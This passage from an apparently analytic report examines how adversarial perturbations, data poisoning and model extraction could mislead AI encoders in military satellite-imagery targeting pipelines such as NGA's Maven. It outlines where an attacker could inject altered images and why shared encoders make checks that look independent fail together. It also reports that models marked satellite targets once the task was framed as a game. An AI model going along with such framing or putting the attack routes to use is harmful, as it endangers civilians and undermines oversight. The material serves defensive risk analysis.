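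This kind of test takes little compute once the encoders exist. Four surrogates, three ways of tuning and three tasks make 36 combinations. Attacking 1,000 images per combination, with 50 steps per image, takes 1.8 million gradient computations, fewer than one pass through Prithvi-EO-2.0's 4.2 million pretraining samples.

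## Intelligence and targeting pipelines built on overhead imagery

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs AI software that finds objects in overhead images for more than 30,000 users, some of whom work on targeting. Official accounts report how many people use the software and how much time it saves, but not how it performs under adversarial attack. Estimating what a perturbation could do to it requires combining experiments on other models with the little that officials and companies have disclosed.

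### What officials and companies have disclosed

The Maven software began as a Pentagon project in 2017, and NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, several other military platforms also receive Maven's detections, so a mistake could reach people who have never used Maven.

Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. It had 20,000 in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Markham said military commands report finding objects in as much as 80 percent less time. Other automated tools, which detect changes, extract features and recognise patterns, do about 30 percent of basic analytic work.

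As director, Frank Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency's mission comes down to targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, report that US forces use the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Their account shows that the software informs such decisions, but not that it makes them.

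Companies supply a growing share of both the images and the analysis. Edwards (2024), in *NGA Selects 10 Vendors for $290M Luno A Commercial Data Contract*, lists Airbus and BlackSky among ten firms competing to provide computer vision and analysis from unclassified commercial imagery. Vance (2026) reports in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* that NGA asked companies in July 2026 for AI that detects changes worldwide. "Foundation GEOINT" refers to base mapping, not foundation models. BlackSky also plans to use AI to recognise targets and assess the effects of strikes, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ укажет, кого уничтожить первым. Как выглядит новая эпоха тотального цифрового шпионажа*.

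Arms-control analysts use similar tools. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) describes a joint project in which the company Orbital Insight used machine learning to help identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran.

### Which uses involve foundation models

Officials have said less about the kinds of model they use. In May 2025 Whitworth said NGA was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own reporting (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, 2025). A year later Markham said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). The same article describes Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon to deploy AI on classified networks. NGA's new office for buying commercial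 technology quickly will begin with computer vision and large language models (ISS Tracker, *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*).

General-purpose foundation models are therefore entering classified work, but these statements do not identify the encoder that Maven's detectors use. It could be a public encoder, a private one or a conventional network trained from scratch. A company that builds detectors for NGA has the same incentive as other developers to start from a public encoder, which saves most of the cost of training. That makes a grey-box attack plausible, but no public evidence confirms that a targeting system is vulnerable to one.

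Chinese researchers have described a system in which a language model directs image-analysis tools and gets past obstacles without human help (Kong, *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, May 2026). The article's keywords include GeoChat, but that does not mean the system uses it.

Commercial models will also do this kind of work for people outside government. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked models to mark and prioritise targets in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, and, in separate exercises, to find targets and people in drone images. The models usually complied. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half complied immediately and almost all did once told the task was part of a game.

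Vals AI studied whether models refuse, not how easily altered pixels would mislead them. Jaff and Ozerov also did not assess targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows.

### What accreditation covers

In August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for national security use. NGA (2024) explained that accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's development and test procedures. By that definition, assessors judge how a developer built and tested a model rather than attack it themselves. The definition also doesn't specify what the model must be robust to, so a developer could have careful procedures for haze and new terrain without ever computing an adversarial perturbation.

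By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to join a 90-day accreditation process. ISS Tracker's article describes accreditation as a possible advantage for a company, which suggests that it is not yet required for every sale. Classified procedures or broader Pentagon test rules may require adversarial tests. A sound test needs little computing, so time should not be the main obstacle.

Other official guidance focuses on protecting data. A May 2025 document from US security agencies, available through the FBI's IC3, recommends ways to secure the data used to train and operate AI systems. Its intended readers include the owners of national security systems. An agency could follow every recommendation without learning how its encoder responds to a perturbation.

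These public sources contain no confirmed use of an adversarial perturbation in a real operation. Jingjie He discusses military uses of adversarial camouflage, but writes that its security implications for satellite remote sensing still need thorough investigation. A dedicated search might find a confirmed case, and a government that had used or suffered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

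### From the satellite to a nominated target

Suppose a satellite photographs a military aircraft parked at an airfield. A ground station receives the data, and a supplier turns them into an image, aligns it with a map and sends it to users. An encoder converts the image into an embedding, which a detector uses to look for aircraft. Other software captions the image or retrieves earlier reports on the airfield. An analyst reviews the results, and someone may then nominate the aircraft as a target, which means proposing it for attack with its location and the supporting evidence.

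The table lists the minimum an attacker needs at each stage. It describes a generic pipeline because Maven's full design is not public.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Control of the aircraft or the ground around it | Printed patterns on cars and miniature aircraft |
| File handling | A way to edit the image file | Digital attacks, and tests of resizing and compression |
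| Encoder | A copy of the encoder or a close relative | Embedding attacks on DINOv2, CLIP and SAM |
| Detection | Nothing more if the encoder is known, though the head helps | Attacks on aerial-image classifiers and change detection |
| Captioning or retrieval | A copy of the image-text model or a similar one | GeoThreat and CloudWeb |
| Analyst | An image that looks ordinary, or no alert at all | Almost none with trained analysts |
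| Nomination | Influence over the records that support the target | None |

An attacker has to compute a perturbation that works and get it into the image. A public encoder helps only with the first step. The attacker still has to change either the scene or the image file, and printed patterns lose much of their effect between the ground and the sensor.

According to a National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the US Air Force, the most likely risks to military AI come through cyber access to training or operational data, the model, its software or its output. An intruder with such access could edit a satellite image, but one who can alter the output could delete the detection without computing an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the imagery before delivery, for example through a supplier, but can't reach the agency's own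 network.

The timing of the edit also matters, because resizing or compressing the image afterward may make a fine pattern ineffective. This happened when Hartnett and colleagues shrank an image by about a tenth. An attacker would prefer to edit the file as late as possible, or would need to know the later processing well enough to simulate it.

A digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key, can expose any edit, even a one-level change to a single pixel. However, ordinary processing also changes the file, so each organisation that resamples or compresses an image has to check the old signature and add a new one. An attacker inside one of those organisations can edit the image between those two steps. Signatures also can't protect against a pattern placed on the ground, because the pattern is already in the image when it is first signed.

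CloudWeb changed the image so that a system retrieved the wrong texts, but an attacker who can add documents to the system's archive could mislead it without changing the image. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists such archives as targets of data poisoning, along with training sets and pretrained models. It stresses that users may never see the original manipulation, only its effects on an answer or a recommendation.

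Researchers know much less about how people respond to altered images. Most participants in Han and colleagues' small test judged an optimised cloud artificial, but they had been asked about its realism. An analyst with hundreds of images to check and no warning might not look for an artificial cloud. The experiments also used few if any trained analysts, and none traced the effect of a perturbation through to the nomination of a target.

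### One encoder behind several checks

An agency might use the same frozen encoder for its aircraft detector, change detector, captioning tool and archive search. A single attack on the encoder can then mislead all four tools, even though their different heads and outputs make them look like separate checks. If an attacker moves the embedding of an airfield image far enough towards that of an empty apron, the detector finds no aircraft, the change detector finds no change, the caption describes bare concrete, and the archive search returns earlier reports from when the apron was empty.

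An analyst could take this agreement as strong confirmation. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50 percent chance that an aircraft is present and consults three tools. Each reports an empty apron 90 percent of the time when it is empty, and 30 percent of the time when an attacked aircraft is there. These figures are invented for illustration. If the tools err independently, three reports of an empty apron reduce the chance of an aircraft to about 4 percent:

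$$\frac{0.3^3}{0.3^3+0.9^3}=\frac{1}{28}$$

If the tools always give the same answer because they share an embedding, the second and third reports add no information. The chance that the aircraft is present despite the reports is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the tools are independent will underestimate that chance by a factor of about seven.

#### An illustration with two sensors

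The same problem arises when an agency adds a second sensor. Suppose an optical model and a radar model each miss an attacked target 30 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they fail on exactly the same targets, both miss it 30 percent of the time, and the second sensor adds no protection.

Real systems will probably fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be each model's miss rate and *c* the share of cases in which the models fail or succeed together because of a common cause. In the other cases they err independently, so

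$$P(\text{both miss})=c\,q+(1-c)\,q^2$$

With *q* at 0.3 and *c* at one half, both models miss the same 19.5 percent of attacked targets, more than double the share expected if the models were independent.

The formula applies when an agency raises an alert if either model finds a target. An agency worried about striking the wrong target might require both models to agree. The table compares the two rules, also assuming that each model reports a false target at 30 percent of the sites where an attacker tries to create one.

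| Rule for an alert | Missed targets, independent | Missed targets, shared | False targets, independent | False targets, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model reports a target | 9% | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Both models report a target | 51% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

The 51 percent figures are the chance that at least one of two independent models errs, or 1 − 0.7². If the models tend to fail together, a rule meant to catch hidden targets misses more of them, and a rule meant to prevent false targets accepts more of them. Each rule makes the opposite error less often, but an agency that chose its rule to avoid civilian deaths gains little from missing fewer aircraft.

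#### How much failure real models would share

The 30 percent rate and the case of fully shared failure are assumptions. Attacks transferred best between models with the same encoder weights, which suggests that such models share some failures, but those experiments measured average losses. Estimating *c* would require attacking two models and recording whether they fail on the same targets. The published tests on overhead images do not report this.

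A shared encoder also does not carry a perturbation from one image to another. If an attacker can edit only the optical file, a separate radar model still receives a clean image and misses targets at its usual rate. If the attacked optical model misses 30 percent of targets and the radar model misses 5 percent, both will miss the same target 1.5 percent of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The joint miss rate approaches 30 percent only if the attacker can edit both images, or if one model processes them together so that a change in one can corrupt the features of the other.

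Repeated images of the same place offer some protection. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* considered a classifier that sees one location several times, though only in digital tests. If a classifier misses a target 30 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the target escapes detection in five images in a row about 0.2 percent of the time. Changes in shadows, viewing angle and weather may make a printed pattern fail on some passes. These changes are less of an obstacle to an intruder at an imagery supplier, because the intruder can compute a new perturbation for each file.

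Buying models from many companies does not guarantee independent checks. The ten Luno A suppliers might use ten unrelated encoders, or several might have fine-tuned the same one. A buyer could ask each supplier which pretrained weights it started from and which layers it retrained, then make sure that models meant to check each other started from different weights. This takes less work than hardening an encoder, but it gives less protection against attacks designed to work on many encoders, such as GeoThreat.

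### Missed targets

A missed target usually leaves no sign of the error. A false alarm prompts someone to look, but an analyst may never open an image that the detector has marked as empty, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool a person.

In war, a missed air-defence battery first endangers the crews who fly past it. In arms control, if analysts miss a hidden centrifuge plant, inspectors don't know where to ask for access. A miss can also harm civilians if the overlooked object is a playground, a row of tents or an ambulance whose presence should have stopped an attack. Armed forces rarely have a reason to hide such things from an enemy's models. But a perturbation aimed at a shared encoder can also affect detectors that the attacker didn't target, so an attempt to hide a rocket launcher could also hide the school next to it.

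Adversarial perturbations could raise or lower the risk of escalation. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI could search satellite, radar and acoustic data continuously and cover far more than human analysts could. If a government believed it had found all 50 of a rival's mobile missile launchers, but a perturbation had hidden 5, it might launch a surprise attack expecting to destroy them all and then face retaliation from the 5 it missed.

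A state that expects its launchers to stay hidden has less reason to fire early for fear of losing them. Hiding weapons can therefore make a crisis safer if both sides know that some will survive, but more dangerous if the side searching for them trusts its models too much. Adversarial perturbations are particularly likely to cause this overconfidence because they can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

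### False targets

A single false target can lead to a mistaken strike, and a large number of them can cause analysts to miss real targets. Jingjie He argues that adversarial camouflage could in theory create decoys and that the resulting false alarms could overwhelm a system, especially one that tracks moving objects. Suppose a team can check 200 alerts a day and normally receives 100, all genuine. If decoys add 900 more and the team picks alerts at random, it checks one in five and misses about 80 of the genuine ones, even though the detector found every real object.

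One convincing false target is more dangerous to civilians than a flood of alerts, because the flood would be noticeable, while the false target may lead to a strike. A false detection of missiles moving into firing position could also worsen a crisis, since the opposing side may have only minutes to decide whether it is real.

The US strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows that a false target can get civilians killed even when no one has perturbed the imagery. A commentary on longform.social gives a death toll of at least 165, most of them children, and cites *The New York Times* as reporting that military investigators blamed bad data. The building had once belonged to the Iranian military and became a school about a decade ago, but the intelligence records still showed its former use.

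The commentary then blames an AI targeting system for selecting the building, but the newspaper passage it quotes says only that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed* classes Minab as a failure of information rather than of the AI system itself.

The strike is therefore not evidence about adversarial attacks, but it is relevant to the value of human review. People, like models, can fail in the same way as one another. If the officers who create, check and approve a target all rely on the same outdated record, their three sign-offs provide only one independent check.

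### How much perturbations matter next to decoys and bad data

Jingjie He makes the case for taking adversarial attacks seriously. She describes arms-control monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers, in which AI helps the seeker but also gives the hider new ways to interfere. Four kinds of attack concern her:

- **Data poisoning** corrupts the training data.
- **Model evasion** alters the images that a finished model reads, and covers the perturbations discussed so far.
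- **Data inference** recovers sensitive training data from a model.
- **Model extraction** uses repeated queries to a private model to train a copy of it.

An attacker who extracts a copy of a model can use it as a surrogate for transfer attacks, even if the model's weights were never released. Extraction requires access to the model's outputs, which an outsider is unlikely to have for a classified system. If the system is built on a public encoder, the attacker can use that encoder as the surrogate and skip extraction.

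She recommends controls on data and models, more robust models, better monitoring, shared knowledge of threats, and risk management that can adapt and recover. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), a conference abstract, had already proposed much the same list, with contingency planning as a separate item. The list is sensible but broad, and it does not rank the threats or show how likely each is. The published physical trials support the evasion threat only for cameras much closer to the ground than a satellite.

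Bresnick and Probasco argue that the rise of AI analysis of large amounts of data opens the way to data corruption as a military strategy, and that this could also profoundly affect civilian uses of data. An adversary could use false records, planted documents or poisoned training images as well as small changes to pixels, and one corrupted source may affect decisions for years.

That case is in some ways stronger than the case against perturbations alone. Outdated records made a school look like a military building without any gradient-based attack. A poisoned public encoder could also pass a hidden weakness to every model built on it, whereas an evasion attack has to alter each scene or file. But it is uncertain how difficult poisoning would be in practice. Bishoff and colleagues altered 10 percent of the training images to poison their city-scene models. The agency's shared store of commercial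 imagery holds 1.4 million images, according to NGA (2025), so an attacker who needed the same proportion would have to alter 140,000 of them. Other kinds of poisoning may require altering far fewer.

#### The argument for decoys and human review

A sceptic could argue that armed forces have cheaper and more reliable ways to mislead an enemy. An inflatable aircraft looks like an aircraft to a person and to any encoder, and a net or hangar hides a real one from both. Neither method requires knowledge of the enemy's software, and commanders can check the result by photographing it from above. An adversarial perturbation requires a good guess about the model, may fail after printing or resizing, and does not fool a person who looks at the image.

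Adversarial patterns may attract attention by signaling that there is something worth hiding. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* describes a detector trained to find the patterns themselves in satellite images.

History offers some evidence that militaries can use fragile technology. Researchers at RAND compare AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept developing devices to counter the other's. Radar remained useful even though an enemy could interfere with it. The comparison is less reassuring for unnoticed attacks. Jamming often produces visible noise on the operator's screen, while a successful adversarial perturbation can leave the image looking normal and the model's confidence high.

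Matt Korda wrote *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) after Google Earth launched a tool that could add invented objects to satellite views. Google temporarily withdrew the tool a day after its launch. Korda doubts that such images alone would start wars or influence targeting, and worries more about public panic and lost trust in genuine evidence. His doubt probably also applies to adversarial perturbations when several independent sources support a target, since an attacker would have to corrupt them all.

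Human review is the most important defense against adversarial attacks, but it works much better against false targets than missed ones. An analyst who opens an image in which the model has falsely detected an aircraft will see an empty apron, because a small perturbation changes the model's answer without visibly changing the scene. If the perturbation hides a real aircraft from the model, an analyst can correct the error only by opening the image. NGA says it receives more data than human analysts can process, so software must decide which images they see first, or at all.

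Faster targeting further weakens review because reviewers have less time to seek another image or ask where a record came from. In Federal News Network's *Behind effective drone warfare, a living globe of geospatial data* (2026), Will Cocos says that the targeting cycle has become much faster in Ukraine and in US operational units. NGA also aims to supply computer-vision models for autonomous systems, where a person may not check each detection.

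Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, advise commanders to balance their enthusiasm for AI decision tools with an understanding of what the tools can and cannot do. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that militaries should evaluate people, data, models and institutions together, because AI spreads the work of thinking across all of them. An adversarial test would then measure how often an analyst using a model reaches the wrong conclusion about an attacked image. The model's error rate alone could overstate the danger if analysts catch most of its mistakes, or understate it if they trust several tools that share an encoder.

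The sceptical reply is persuasive when people examine a single target closely using several sources. Decoys, camouflage and stale records are also better documented than perturbations, and an agency with a limited budget should probably deal with them first. Perturbations matter more in searches over large areas, where a model discards most images before anyone sees them, and for objects too big to hide under a camouflage net. An intruder who can edit files would also value a change that people do not notice, because they may then keep their access for months.

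An agency can reduce that risk by having analysts examine a random sample of images in which the software found nothing. Small perturbations leave the aircraft visible to people, so this check works even if the agency doesn't know the attack or the encoder. The rarer the hidden targets, the more images analysts need to examine. If one in 1,000 images without detections contains a hidden target, and analysts always recognise it, they need to examine about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one target.
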